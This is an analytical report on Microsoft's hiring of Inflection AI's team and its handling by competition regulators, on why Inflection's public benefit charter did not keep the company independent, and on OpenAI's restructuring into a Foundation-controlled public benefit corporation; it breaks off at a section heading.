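The Information first reported the price, putting Microsoft's payment to Inflection at about $650 million. A person familiar with the deal told Bloomberg that about $620 million was for the licence and $30 million for the waiver. Fast Company Middle East's *Microsoft's Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion* gives the same figure for the licence but $33 million for the waiver. It reports that the companies confirmed the licence fee, although both declined to comment on the record, so the confirmation must have been informal.

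The only figure from an official source for Microsoft's payment is a minimum. The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition office, put it at more than €400 million in *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024).

Inflection's investors did not do especially well. According to Fast Company's source, the company promised $1.50 for every dollar invested in its first funding round and $1.10 for every dollar in the second, in June 2023. An internal document the magazine obtained estimates the cost of buying back shares at $380 million. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about a sixth of the $4 billion at which investors had valued the company nine months earlier.

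These figures are hard to reconcile. If the second round brought in $1.3 billion in cash, paying $1.10 on each dollar would have cost $1.43 billion, more than twice what Microsoft paid Inflection. At $1.50 per dollar, $380 million would repay only about $253 million of investment. The reports don't establish the reason, but Inflection may have returned unspent cash, some of the investment may have come as computing power instead of money, or some large investors may have kept their shares.

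The estimate that the whole deal was worth more than $1 billion also comes from one unnamed source, who included the pay that Microsoft promised to Suleyman and the others. Suleyman's package consisted of a salary, bonuses and Microsoft stock that vests over ten years. A Microsoft source told Fast Company Middle East that the size of the package depended partly on how much of Inflection he owned. If this is right, Microsoft paid Suleyman for some of his stake through his new job, and his payoff was not limited to the 10% or 50% gain that other investors got.

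| Term | Figure | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Staff hired | Almost all | Confirmed by the CMA, which removed the number; press reports say most of 70 |
| Value of Microsoft's payment | More than €400 million | Confirmed by the Bundeskartellamt |
| Licence | $620 million | Reported; informally confirmed, according to Fast Company Middle East |
| Waiver | $30 million to $33 million | Reported |
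| Return to investors | $1.50 (first round) and $1.10 (second round) per dollar | Reported, from one unnamed source |
| Share buy-back | $380 million | Inflection's own forecast, in a leaked document |
| Whole deal, including pay | More than $1 billion | One unnamed source's estimate |

### Britain's decision

Microsoft told the CMA that merger law did not apply because no businesses had combined. It described the staff and the licence as "bare assets" that any employer might acquire in the market. It argued that the employees had each chosen to resign, and that it did not control what became of Inflection's business because Inflection still owned Pi and could license its technology to anyone.

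The CMA disagreed. British law defines an enterprise as all or part of the activities of a business, regardless of which legal entity carries them on. The CMA therefore asked whether Microsoft had gained more than it could have by recruiting engineers and buying rights one at a time. It decided that Microsoft had, because the team brought shared know-how, settled ways of working and projects already under way, and continued developing consumer AI inside Microsoft. It also reasoned that AI models go out of date so quickly that the people who develop them are the core of the business. Hiring this team would have counted as acquiring an enterprise even without the licence.

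The deal also had to be big enough for the CMA to review. Inflection's British turnover was too small, so the regulator used another test, under which the merged businesses must supply at least 25% of some product in Britain. It counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's because it considered that Microsoft's 2019 investment gave the company material influence over OpenAI. This gave Microsoft and Inflection a combined 60% to 70% of chatbot visits. Microsoft's Copilot and Inflection's Pi had no more than 5% each, so on this measure the deal would not have qualified for review if Microsoft had not invested in OpenAI.

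The CMA opened its formal inquiry on 16 July 2024 and cleared the deal on 4 September, without moving to a longer second phase. It had paused its statutory clock for about a month that spring because the companies had not complied with its demands for information.

The CMA cleared the deal because it thought Inflection was a weak competitor. Rival developers did not regard Pi's emotional intelligence as a serious threat, and the CMA thought they could easily copy the features if customers came to value them. None of the potential business customers who had looked at Inflection's models named anything that made them more attractive than those of established suppliers. The CMA expected that Inflection would have had great difficulty winning customers if it had stayed as it was.

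Although the CMA cleared the deal, its decision is a warning to buyers. It established that the CMA can treat the hiring of a team as a merger, and a deal involving a lab with many more users than Pi had might not be cleared so easily. The CMA's duty is to promote competition for the benefit of consumers, so its inquiry did not cover whether a company with a public purpose should have let its team go.

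### The European Union and Germany

The European Commission (2024) also considered the deal a merger, or "concentration" in EU law. It found that the deal included all the assets needed to transfer Inflection's position in AI models and chatbots to Microsoft. It also noted that Inflection announced on the day of the deal that it was moving to a different business, which left the market with one fewer competitor.

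The deal was too small for the Commission to review on its own because Inflection had so little revenue. In July 2024 the Commission invited member states to refer the case under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which lets national governments ask for a review of smaller mergers. Seven did so. On 3 September the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about Illumina's purchase of the cancer-test company Grail, that a country cannot refer a deal that its own law gives it no power to review. All seven countries withdrew their requests, and on 18 September the Commission announced that it would take no decision.

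The Dutch regulator, the ACM, was one of the seven. It had worried that Microsoft was removing an innovative newcomer, which would leave consumers and businesses with fewer options. Its chairman, Martijn Snoep, said an investigation was necessary because it remained to be seen whether the deal would do any harm. The ACM has asked for a "call-in power", which would let it examine a merger below the usual thresholds if it suspects a problem.

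Germany's competition office, the Bundeskartellamt, can review a takeover worth more than €400 million even if the target has little turnover, provided that the target has substantial operations in Germany. The office examined Microsoft's contracts with Inflection and with Inflection's shareholders, and concluded in November 2024 that together they amounted to a "de facto takeover". The price was high enough, but Pi had too few users in Germany for Inflection's operations there to count as substantial, so the office closed the case. Its president, Andreas Mundt, said that German law allows it to review such hirings and to prohibit them if necessary.

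The German and British authorities thus agreed that a hiring deal can fall under merger law even if the company that loses its staff continues to exist, and the European Commission took much the same view.

### The American inquiry

US regulators have published no decision on the deal, although both companies are based in the United States. In June 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal competition law, was investigating whether Microsoft had structured the deal to gain control of Inflection while avoiding a merger review. According to a summary of that report in the trade publication Redmond Channel Partner (2024), the FTC had subpoenaed both companies for documents going back two years.

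American law requires companies to notify the government before completing large mergers, and in 2024 the threshold was $119.5 million. The reported licence fee was five times that, so the case depends on whether a licence and a set of job offers count as an acquisition. Microsoft maintained that they did not. In a statement printed in Neowin's *The FTC has reportedly started an antitrust probe of Microsoft's deal*, it said it was confident it had met its reporting obligations and that Inflection remained free to pursue its independent business.

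In January 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency was beginning to examine deals like Microsoft's with Inflection, to make sure companies were not using them to avoid merger review (Bloomberg Government, *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says*, 2026). In June, more than two years after Microsoft hired Inflection's team, he told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that the FTC had become better at spotting such deals before they close and was still studying whether its existing powers were enough.

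### Inflection after the deal

Sean White became Inflection's chief executive on the day of the announcement. He had previously been head of research and development at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Hoffman stayed on as a director. The company announced a new management team in May 2024 and described the change in its press releases as a "refounding".

White turned the company towards business customers. Inflection offered its model to other companies under licence and through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. In October 2024 it launched Inflection for Enterprise and gave developers access to its models. The following month it announced the purchase of three smaller companies. Tech Brew's *Inflection's CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025) describes White as more interested in practical uses for businesses than in chasing superintelligence, AI far more capable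 than people. No later funding round or sale of the company has come to light.

Pi continued on a smaller scale. In August 2024 Inflection began to limit the number of messages free users could send, to save computing power for its business products. It also let users export their data so they could take their conversations to another chatbot. In its submissions to the CMA, Microsoft cited the announcement of these changes as evidence that Inflection still controlled Pi's future. Inflection did control Pi, but the people who had built it now worked on Copilot.

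In November 2025 Suleyman announced a team at Microsoft to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence", which he says should remain under human control and serve people. Microsoft is an ordinary corporation, so no public benefit charter governs his work there.

Inflection appears to have remained a public benefit corporation. Undated job adverts on Hirebase call it a public benefit company and give its mission as harnessing AI to improve human well-being and productivity, the opening words of the purpose its founders announced in 2023. The adverts omit the original references to individual freedoms, the common good and future generations, though a recruiter may have shortened the text. The founders' original post was still on the company's website in 2026. The charter on file in Delaware would confirm the company's status, but nothing suggests that shareholders voted to change it. They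 had little reason to, since a mission of improving well-being and productivity suits a supplier of business software as well as it suited a companion chatbot.

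## Why did Inflection's public benefit charter not keep the company independent?

Inflection's announced purpose was to improve human well-being and productivity. Neither that purpose nor the PBC statute required the company to stay independent, so the directors could let Microsoft hire the team and still maintain that they had followed the charter.

Four legal rules might have hindered the deal: the directors' balancing duty, a shareholder vote, a shareholder lawsuit and the employees' contracts. No court has ruled on it, so how each rule applied to Inflection has to be inferred from the law and other cases.

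### The balancing duty

Inflection's directors had to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affected, and the public benefit. They could defend the Microsoft deal on all three. Investors got their money back with a gain, the staff got jobs at a richer company, and users kept Pi. The case was weakest on public benefit, because the team went to work for an ordinary corporation. But the directors could argue that the same people would do more for human well-being with Microsoft's computing power than at a start-up that had few options left, and the law did not require them to be right about that.

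Inflection's directors had to be informed and disinterested to get the protection of section 365(b). Simmerman and colleagues expect it to give boards wide latitude after *Drakes Landing*, the 2026 ruling on the student lender MPower. But the shareholders in that case conceded that the directors who approved the deal had no personal stake in it. Inflection's shareholders would not have conceded this so easily, because Suleyman and Simonyan were about to become Microsoft executives and Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board. Section 365(c) excuses a director's ownership of shares in the PBC, but not a job with the other side of the deal.

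A court would therefore probably have refused this protection to any of the three who voted on the deal as a director, but that would have done little for the mission. In an ordinary conflict case, Delaware judges ask whether the process and price were fair to the company and its shareholders. A judge might have found that Microsoft paid too little, but probably not that Inflection should have stayed a safety-minded lab.

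### Microsoft and Hoffman on both sides

Microsoft was Inflection's shareholder, lender and competitor before it became its licensee. Inflection's chief operating officer later said that "Microsoft has no investment in our company", so Microsoft seems to have given up its shares around the time of the deal.

Hoffman also had ties to both companies. Microsoft disclosed in a quarterly report that two investment vehicles linked to him each held less than 10% of Inflection when the companies signed the deal. They were Reprogrammed Interchange and a group of entities belonging to Greylock, the venture capital firm where he is a partner. Microsoft said Hoffman did not take part in the board meetings that reviewed and approved the deal.

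This recusal protected Microsoft's shareholders from overpaying for a company in which one of their directors had a stake, but it did not protect Inflection, whose interests Hoffman also had a duty to serve. Inflection, a private company, has not said whether he recused himself there too.

Hoffman had resigned from OpenAI's board in March 2023 over conflicts of interest, citing his AI investments at Greylock and his role at Inflection, according to GeekWire. He stayed on Microsoft's board, though Microsoft was also building a chatbot that competed with Pi. In June 2026 he decided not to stand for re-election, and Microsoft said the decision was not due to any disagreement (Reuters' *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman to step down from Microsoft's board*, 2026).

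Om Malik, a technology writer and investor, thought the arrangement looked brazen. He pointed out that Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates had also invested in Inflection, and that $650 million was a lot to pay for a model that few developers used. He saw the licence fee as a way around the antitrust authorities.

Hoffman's ties to both companies surely made the deal easier to arrange, but they are weak evidence that Microsoft overpaid to benefit him. Inflection had raised most of its money at a $4 billion valuation, and those investors reportedly made 10%. Amazon and Google also made very similar deals with other start-ups that year, so a director's conflict of interest isn't needed to explain the deal's structure.

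### The shareholder votes

Delaware law gives shareholders a vote on a merger. Inflection did not merge with anyone, so that rule did not apply.

A second rule comes closer. Section 271 of Delaware's corporation law, *Sale, lease or exchange of assets; consideration; procedure*, requires a company to get the approval of a majority of its voting stock before it sells, leases or exchanges "all or substantially all" of its assets. According to Faegre Drinker's *The Corporate Guide*, judges apply this rule when the assets are "quantitatively vital" to the company's operation and the sale is out of the ordinary and strikes at the company's existence and purpose. The test is demanding enough that, in the *Hollinger* case of 2004, the Court of Chancery let a newspaper group sell its *Telegraph* titles, roughly half of the business by value, without a vote.

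Inflection's shareholders could have made a reasonable argument under section 271, since the deal was out of the ordinary and Inflection changed its line of business on the same day. Mascarenhas and Holmes, in *Microsoft-backed Inflection Arranges Unusual Payout for Startup's Investors*, called what remained "a shell of its former self". Regulators in Britain, Germany and Brussels considered the parts of the deal together and thought they resembled a takeover.

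Section 271 is narrower than merger law, though. It covers a company's property, which does not include its employees. A non-exclusive licence also lets the owner keep its technology and license it to others. Delaware judges generally respect the form the parties choose, so the deal probably needed no vote. This is an inference, and a judge who treated the licence, the computing clusters and the staff as a single sale could have disagreed.

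Inflection's weak finances would not have excused it from a shareholder vote if section 271 had applied. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected an exception for insolvent and failing companies in a case about Stream TV. Stream's charter went further than the statute by giving one class of shareholders a vote on any disposal of substantially all the company's assets "or intellectual property". Nothing public indicates whether Inflection's charter had a similar clause.

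Venture capital investors often negotiate their own right to block a sale, but the standard version does not cover these deals either, because the buyer does not formally acquire anything (Hutchinson 2026, *The Rise of the Pracquisition*). Hutchinson's term "pracquisition" is short for "practically an acquisition".

A shareholder vote would probably have made no difference. According to the CMA, Microsoft would not make any job offers until Inflection and its shareholders had waived their claims against it. In waiving them, the shareholders accepted the deal, and the waiver bound them more tightly than a vote would have. Shareholders can also use a vote to hold out for more money as easily as to defend the mission.

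### A lawsuit by shareholders

Holders of 2% of Inflection's stock could have sued the directors for neglecting the balancing duty. At the $4 billion valuation, that meant a stake of $80 million if all shares were worth the same. Inflection had raised about $1.5 billion, much of it from a handful of rich backers, so several of them must have passed the threshold alone or in pairs.

Inflection's investors had no reason to use their right to sue. Hutchinson argues that a buyer that only wants the staff still pays for a licence because the fee buys off claims that investors could otherwise bring against the founders and the board. The payment also lets the directors describe the transaction as an ordinary sale of technology rights, and it gives the investors money they could lose by objecting.

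By an estimate she cites, investors in Inflection's first round, who put in $225 million, earned the equivalent of 25% a year. Those in the second round earned about 14% a year, because they got their 10% gain within nine months. Venture capitalists hope for much more, and according to one report, Inflection's backers dreamed of a company worth over $1 trillion. But 14% a year is a good return from a company that could not find a business model.

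Hoffman wrote that all the investors would have "a good outcome today" and that he expected further gains, which suggests that some of them kept their shares. For those investors, suing would have meant taking action against the directors of a company they still partly owned. Others had ties to Microsoft, and all who signed the waiver had given up their claims against Microsoft. Any damages in a derivative suit would have gone to Inflection.

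A shareholder who cared only about the mission would also have struggled to find a useful remedy, because a judge can award damages or block a contract but cannot order seventy engineers to return to Inflection.

### Employment contracts

Inflection was based in Palo Alto, and California law makes it unusually hard for a company to keep its people by contract. The state has voided non-compete clauses since 1872. Since January 2024 it has also been illegal for employers there to put such a clause in a contract, and the state refuses to enforce clauses that employees signed elsewhere. Most employees can resign at any time.

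A company still has some legal protection when staff leave. They may not take trade secrets, and the employer normally owns the code and models they built. An executive who recruits colleagues for a rival before resigning may breach the duty of loyalty. Inflection therefore had a possible claim against Microsoft and Suleyman, depending on how the recruiting happened, but the waiver and the licence removed most of that legal risk.

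Silicon Valley companies usually keep staff by giving them shares that they earn over several years. This works only if the shares look valuable. By early 2024, Inflection's shares looked far less promising, and Microsoft could offer its own stock instead.

Inflection's public benefit charter was a contract among the company, its directors and its shareholders. It did not bind employees, so an engineer who joined because of the company's purpose was as free to leave as anyone else.

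### What the company could have refused

The deal avoided the charter, which bound the corporation but did not stop the founders and staff from leaving with what they knew. Hutchinson says the buyer in such a deal takes a company's assets and people but leaves its legal structure. A public benefit purpose is part of that structure.

Losing its team hurts an AI company more than it would hurt a mining company, which still has its mines if its managers resign. The AI company keeps the rights to its models, but the CMA found that such models soon lose their value.

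Microsoft had almost done the same thing to OpenAI. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to him and the whole staff. Observers saw this as a potential acquisition of OpenAI without the antitrust review (Robison, 2024, *Why Microsoft's surprise deal with $4 billion startup Inflection is the most…*). The offer lapsed once Altman got his job back. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, which is a much stronger safeguard than anything Inflection had, but Microsoft could have got around it by hiring the staff.

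Inflection still had some bargaining power, because Microsoft needed both the waiver and the licence, which only Inflection could grant. In return, its board could have demanded something for the mission, such as a commitment from Microsoft on safety spending or on how it would use the team's work. No such term is public, though the CMA redacted parts of the agreements before it published its decision.

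The board still had a weak bargaining position. If it had refused the deal, Suleyman could have resigned anyway, and Microsoft could have hired his colleagues a few at a time, with some legal risk. Investors would have lost the roughly $650 million Microsoft was offering. Directors would have needed a strong commitment to the public benefit, and probably patient shareholders, to make a threat to refuse believable.

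*Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 survey in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that AI companies worry too much about shareholders and too little about "superstakeholders", meaning others with a large stake in the company's future profits. AI start-ups are unusually dependent on scarce talent and on the resources of big technology companies, so both can pull a company away from its purpose. The survey makes this argument about OpenAI and Anthropic, but it fits Inflection well, where the pressure came from a funder and from the founders themselves, who wanted to continue their work elsewhere.

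### The founders' explanations

The people involved blamed Inflection's loss of independence on its business. Hoffman and Suleyman were already discussing the company's uncertain future in the autumn of 2023, a few months after it raised $1.3 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inside Startup Inflection AI's 2024 Decision to Join Microsoft* (2025).

Training and running large models costs a great deal, and Pi brought in almost nothing. Inflection said millions of people used Pi every week, but Malik put the figure at barely two million a month. Either figure is small for a company offering a free product while paying for one of the world's largest computing clusters. Microsoft told the CMA that Inflection's consumer work depended on sales to businesses for income, and those sales had hardly begun.

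Pi was also less than Suleyman had planned. Robison writes that Suleyman first wanted to build an AI "chief of staff" to manage a person's work and private life, and that he kept promising it while warning that it would take considerable time. A company spending money at this rate may not have that much time.

These explanations support the defence that Inflection's business failed, rather than its charter. PBC status protects directors who give up profit for the public benefit, but it cannot produce revenue, and Inflection had no profit to give up. An ordinary corporation with the same costs and users would also have looked for a rescuer.

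Most of this defence is right, but it leaves out that Inflection had a choice. The company was not bankrupt, and it survived by turning to business customers. It could have tried this with its original team, but Suleyman wanted something else, so the deal followed from the founder's wishes as well as the company's finances.

The defence also weakens much of the 2023 argument. Suleyman wanted companies that could keep to a purpose under commercial pressure, and the most common such pressure is running out of money. If the charter matters only while a company has enough money, it is least useful to the start-ups that need the most capital.

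### Other start-ups, same deal

Other large technology companies soon copied the structure. Hutchinson compares four of these deals:

| Start-up | Buyer and date | Reported terms | Publicly described as a PBC? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft, March 2024 | About $650 million; investors got $1.50 or $1.10 per dollar | Yes |
| Adept | Amazon, June 2024 | Investors recovered the $414 million they had put in | No |
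| Character.AI | Google, August 2024 | $2.7 billion; investors got about 2.5 times their money, by one estimate | No |
| Enfabrica | Nvidia, September 2025 | Over $900 million in cash and stock, including pay for new hires | No |

The last column is less certain than it looks, because Hutchinson does not discuss the companies' legal forms and only their charters could confirm them. But companies usually advertise PBC status, and nothing public suggests the other three had it.

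Adept was building AI models that could operate software for people. Amazon hired its co-founders and much of its engineering team and licensed its models, and Adept continued under new managers. Character.AI runs a service where people chat with invented characters. Google hired several of its key people, including co-founder Noam Shazeer, and bought a stake in the company and a licence to its technology. Google employees told *The Wall Street Journal* that they did not know what Google would do with that technology, which supports Hutchinson's view that the licence is mostly a payment to the people left behind.

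Nvidia may soon make another such deal. In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that it was in early talks with Reflection AI, a start-up that two former DeepMind researchers founded in 2024. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake*, lists the options as a purchase, a larger investment, a supply of chips, or hiring the staff and licensing the technology. The last could avoid a long regulatory review. Reflection's legal form is not public, but its position resembles Inflection's in early 2024, because the possible buyer is already a large shareholder. Reflection also publishes its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can already download its first model, Beam. A licence would therefore add fairly little, and most of the price would be for the team.

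American authorities may make this kind of deal less attractive. Constantin writes that the Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia designed its earlier licensing deal with the chip start-up Groq, whose two top executives joined Nvidia, to avoid antitrust review. If regulators start to block such deals, they will do so to protect competition, and any benefit to a start-up's public purpose will be incidental.

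### Did PBC status make a difference?

The charter made no visible difference to the outcome. Inflection's founders left, as Adept's and Character.AI's did, its investors were paid, and the company continued with smaller ambitions. Inflection's investors did better than Adept's and worse than Character.AI's, probably because some buyers wanted the team more than others did. Inflection kept Pi running for its users, but Character.AI also kept its chatbot running.

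Four deals are too few to rule out a small effect from PBC status, and some effects would not appear in the public record. Inflection's directors may have discussed the public benefit at length before they agreed, or bargained for something that the CMA removed from its published decision. PBC status may even have made the deal a little easier. *Drakes Landing* has since confirmed that a PBC's directors need not seek the best price when they sell control. Inflection's board did not formally sell control, so this would have mattered only if a court had treated the deal as a sale.

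By 2026, Inflection should have given its stockholders a statement covering March 2024, under the two-year reporting rule in section 366. That statement could reveal more, because it would have to include the board's assessment of how well the company had served its purpose in the period when it lost almost all its staff. Inflection does not have to publish it.

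## How did OpenAI become a public benefit corporation, and on what terms?

OpenAI began as a charity, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware could object when it wanted to offer investors ordinary shares. By contrast, nobody outside Inflection had the power to defend the public purpose in its charter. The attorneys general agreed not to object to OpenAI's plan, on conditions. A nonprofit now appoints the board of OpenAI's public benefit corporation (PBC), and the directors may consider only the mission on questions of safety. The PBC statute doesn't require either of these terms.

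### From charity to capped-profit company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Musk gave $38 million in the early years, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

OpenAI's founders thought donations could pay for the work. By 2018 the board had decided they could not, as the company's lawyers explained to California's attorney general in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). Progress depended on computing power, and the cost was growing very fast. GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1, released two years earlier.

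In 2019 the nonprofit's board set up a for-profit subsidiary, the capped-profit company, which it controlled. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a limit, and any profit beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI warned investors that its duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit, and that it might never make one.

The nonprofit also kept the right to govern AGI. Microsoft, which put billions of dollars into the subsidiary, had rights to OpenAI's technology but not to AGI. On paper, this arrangement was much stronger than a PBC's balancing duty.

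### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman as directors. No investor had the votes to stop it. But nearly all of OpenAI's employees backed Altman, Microsoft offered to hire them, and he had his job back within days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, lost their seats.

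The board gave way because the staff could leave, and Microsoft was able to get Inflection's team four months later for the same reason. Critics who petitioned California in April 2025 said the employees were protecting their financial stake in OpenAI's profits. OpenAI's lawyers called this outrageous and said there was no evidence for it. The employees' stakes did depend on the company's survival, so they had a financial reason to support Altman as well as loyalty, and nobody can tell from the outcome how much each mattered.

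OpenAI says the nonprofit came out of the crisis stronger. It added five independent directors within months, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up a whistleblower hotline. But most of the directors who had used the nonprofit's power against management were gone, and their successors knew what had happened to them.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would turn the subsidiary into a PBC that "will run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would have owned shares and paid for charitable work in health care, education and science, but it would have had no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder.

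OpenAI's lawyers told California that the company wanted a new structure so it could raise money more easily. They said many potential investors had turned down recent funding rounds because OpenAI could not offer them conventional shares, and those who did invest had made their money conditional on a change in the near future. Suleyman's argument had not resolved this funding problem.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024, and California's, Rob Bonta, was conducting one too. Attorneys general represent a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case are all of humanity. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan to end nonprofit control. Under the new plan, the nonprofit would appoint the PBC's directors and own a large stake in the company.

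OpenAI told Bonta that its board had decided this after consulting civic leaders and both attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI may also have wanted to prevent a takeover. Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit in February 2025, and the *Financial Times* reported that month that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights to fend off such bids.

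On 15 May, ten days after the reversal, OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta it was "just not true" that the nonprofit was planning to convert to a for-profit entity, or that OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control over its core work. That was accurate by then. The petition they were answering had been correct when it was written on 9 April, because OpenAI's December plan was still in place and would have removed the nonprofit's control.

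In the same letter, OpenAI's lawyers cited its old promise to put the mission before profit as a safeguard, then explained that the PBC's directors would have only the statute's balancing duty. OpenAI kept nonprofit control but gave up the promise to put the mission first.

### Who owns the company

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the shares at closing, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All own ordinary stock with no cap on returns.

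The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The Foundation's stake implies that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at closing, so with the same number of shares, the company would have to be worth more than $5 trillion to meet that condition. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant would deliver.

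Critics thought the nonprofit received too little. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* cites the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who argued that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. OpenAI replies that the Foundation's stake and warrant together will likely make it the largest long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success.

The disagreement is mostly about what happens if OpenAI does very well. The nonprofit previously had about 2% of the equity, according to 2023 press reports, but it was entitled to all profits above the caps. If OpenAI earns moderate profits, the nonprofit is much better off with 26%. If AGI makes OpenAI as valuable as its founders hoped, the profits above the caps could have been worth far more than 26% of the company. Outsiders can't calculate how valuable OpenAI would have to become for the old arrangement to be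 worth more, because they don't have the terms of the caps and the warrant.

### The Class N share

The Foundation controls the PBC through a separate class of stock, Class N, rather than through its 26% equity stake. Class N gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and the power to remove them. Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could therefore sell all its equity and still choose the board.

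Class N also carries a set of vetoes, which are listed in California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change the mission in its charter
- sell the company or its material assets
- amend its corporate governance guidelines
- issue more Class N stock, or (with narrow exceptions) other stock that can vote on directors
- amend the charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder

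The Foundation could veto a sale of OpenAI's assets to Microsoft, but that veto would not stop researchers from leaving as Inflection's did.

The other shareholders have one power over the board. They can remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the directors in any twelve months, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, a campaign run by legal advocates. A former OpenAI employee was among the signatories. The campaign worries that investors could use the vote against directors who they think care too much about the mission.

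If every share has one vote, removing a director without the Foundation's support would be hard at present. The other shareholders held 74% at closing, so about nine in ten of their votes would have been needed, and Microsoft could have blocked the removal by abstaining. Even if the removal had succeeded, the Foundation would have appointed the replacement. If the Foundation sold its shares, it would keep its power to appoint directors, but investors could remove them more easily because they would need only two-thirds of the votes among themselves.

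The Foundation can also give up Class N voluntarily. The memorandum leaves that decision to the Foundation's board, so the arrangement depends on who sits on that board.

### What the attorneys general required

Bonta signed the memorandum with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, and Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day with largely the same conditions. The most important condition is that the PBC's charter must require directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues.

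In the earlier example of a six-month safety delay that costs $1 billion in sales, an ordinary PBC's directors could decide either way, but OpenAI's directors are not allowed to count the $1 billion as a loss to shareholders.

Directors may still be able to count lost revenue as a harm to the mission, because the rule excludes the shareholders' interest in the money, not the company's need for it. OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, says that the company must be at the cutting edge of AI to be effective at addressing AGI's impact on society. A director could argue in good faith that a delay would reduce revenue, that less revenue would mean weaker models, and that a weaker OpenAI would serve the mission less well.

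The memorandum also doesn't define the limits of safety and security, though the category includes everything the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee decides. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not clearly covering other areas where profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

The committee, which belongs to the Foundation and not the PBC, can act on this rule. A contract between the two organizations gives it "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. It can order the company to reduce a risk or stop a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair must be a Foundation director who is not on the PBC's board, but may attend all of that board's meetings as an observer. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has been chair since before the restructuring.

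The remaining conditions mostly support the Foundation's independence or let the attorneys general keep watch:

- Within a year, at least one more Foundation director had to stay off the PBC's board.
- Most of the PBC's directors must be independent, but the PBC's own board decides who qualifies.
- The PBC must give the Foundation the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board has the last word if they disagree.
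- The PBC must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, a weaker Class N or a move out of the state.
- Senior people from the PBC must be available to meet California's officials every quarter, and Foundation directors twice a year.

The notice period gives California's attorney general no veto, only three weeks to investigate, with experts at the Foundation's expense, and go to court if necessary. California can enforce the memorandum in San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end it alone.

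OpenAI also agreed to publish its Charter as the principles by which the PBC will carry out the mission. The Charter promises that if another careful project with similar values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing and help it. Not For Private Gain notes that this promise would legally bind the PBC only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it is not.

### How it compares with an ordinary PBC

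The December 2024 plan would have created something close to an ordinary PBC. The table, based mainly on Not For Private Gain's comparison, shows that plan alongside the previous company and the one OpenAI actually formed.

| | Capped-profit company, 2019–2025 | December 2024 plan | OpenAI Group PBC, since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The nonprofit's board | Directors elected by shareholders | Directors appointed by the Foundation |
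| Mission and profit | Mission first on everything | At best, a balance | Mission alone on safety and security, a balance on the rest |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | About $30 billion, by press reports | 26%, plus a warrant |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | Only through its safety powers and the board |
| Who can enforce the mission | Attorneys general | Holders of 2% of the stock | Attorneys general, through the Foundation and the memorandum, and holders of 2% of the stock |

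The last row differs most from the statute. An ordinary PBC answers only to its shareholders for neglecting its public benefit. At OpenAI, a public official whose job is to protect the charity can sue the Foundation's directors if they appoint people who ignore the mission, or if the safety committee allows a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons.

The attorneys general could demand this only because OpenAI had been a charity. A founder who wants this kind of supervision today would have to set up a nonprofit first, or find another outsider to hold voting power, as Anthropic did with a trust.

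OpenAI is less firmly tied to its mission than it was before the restructuring. Not For Private Gain calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the December plan but contrary to the charity's purpose. It particularly criticizes the loss of the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. That loss may matter soon, since Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026.

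### Two boards, mostly the same people

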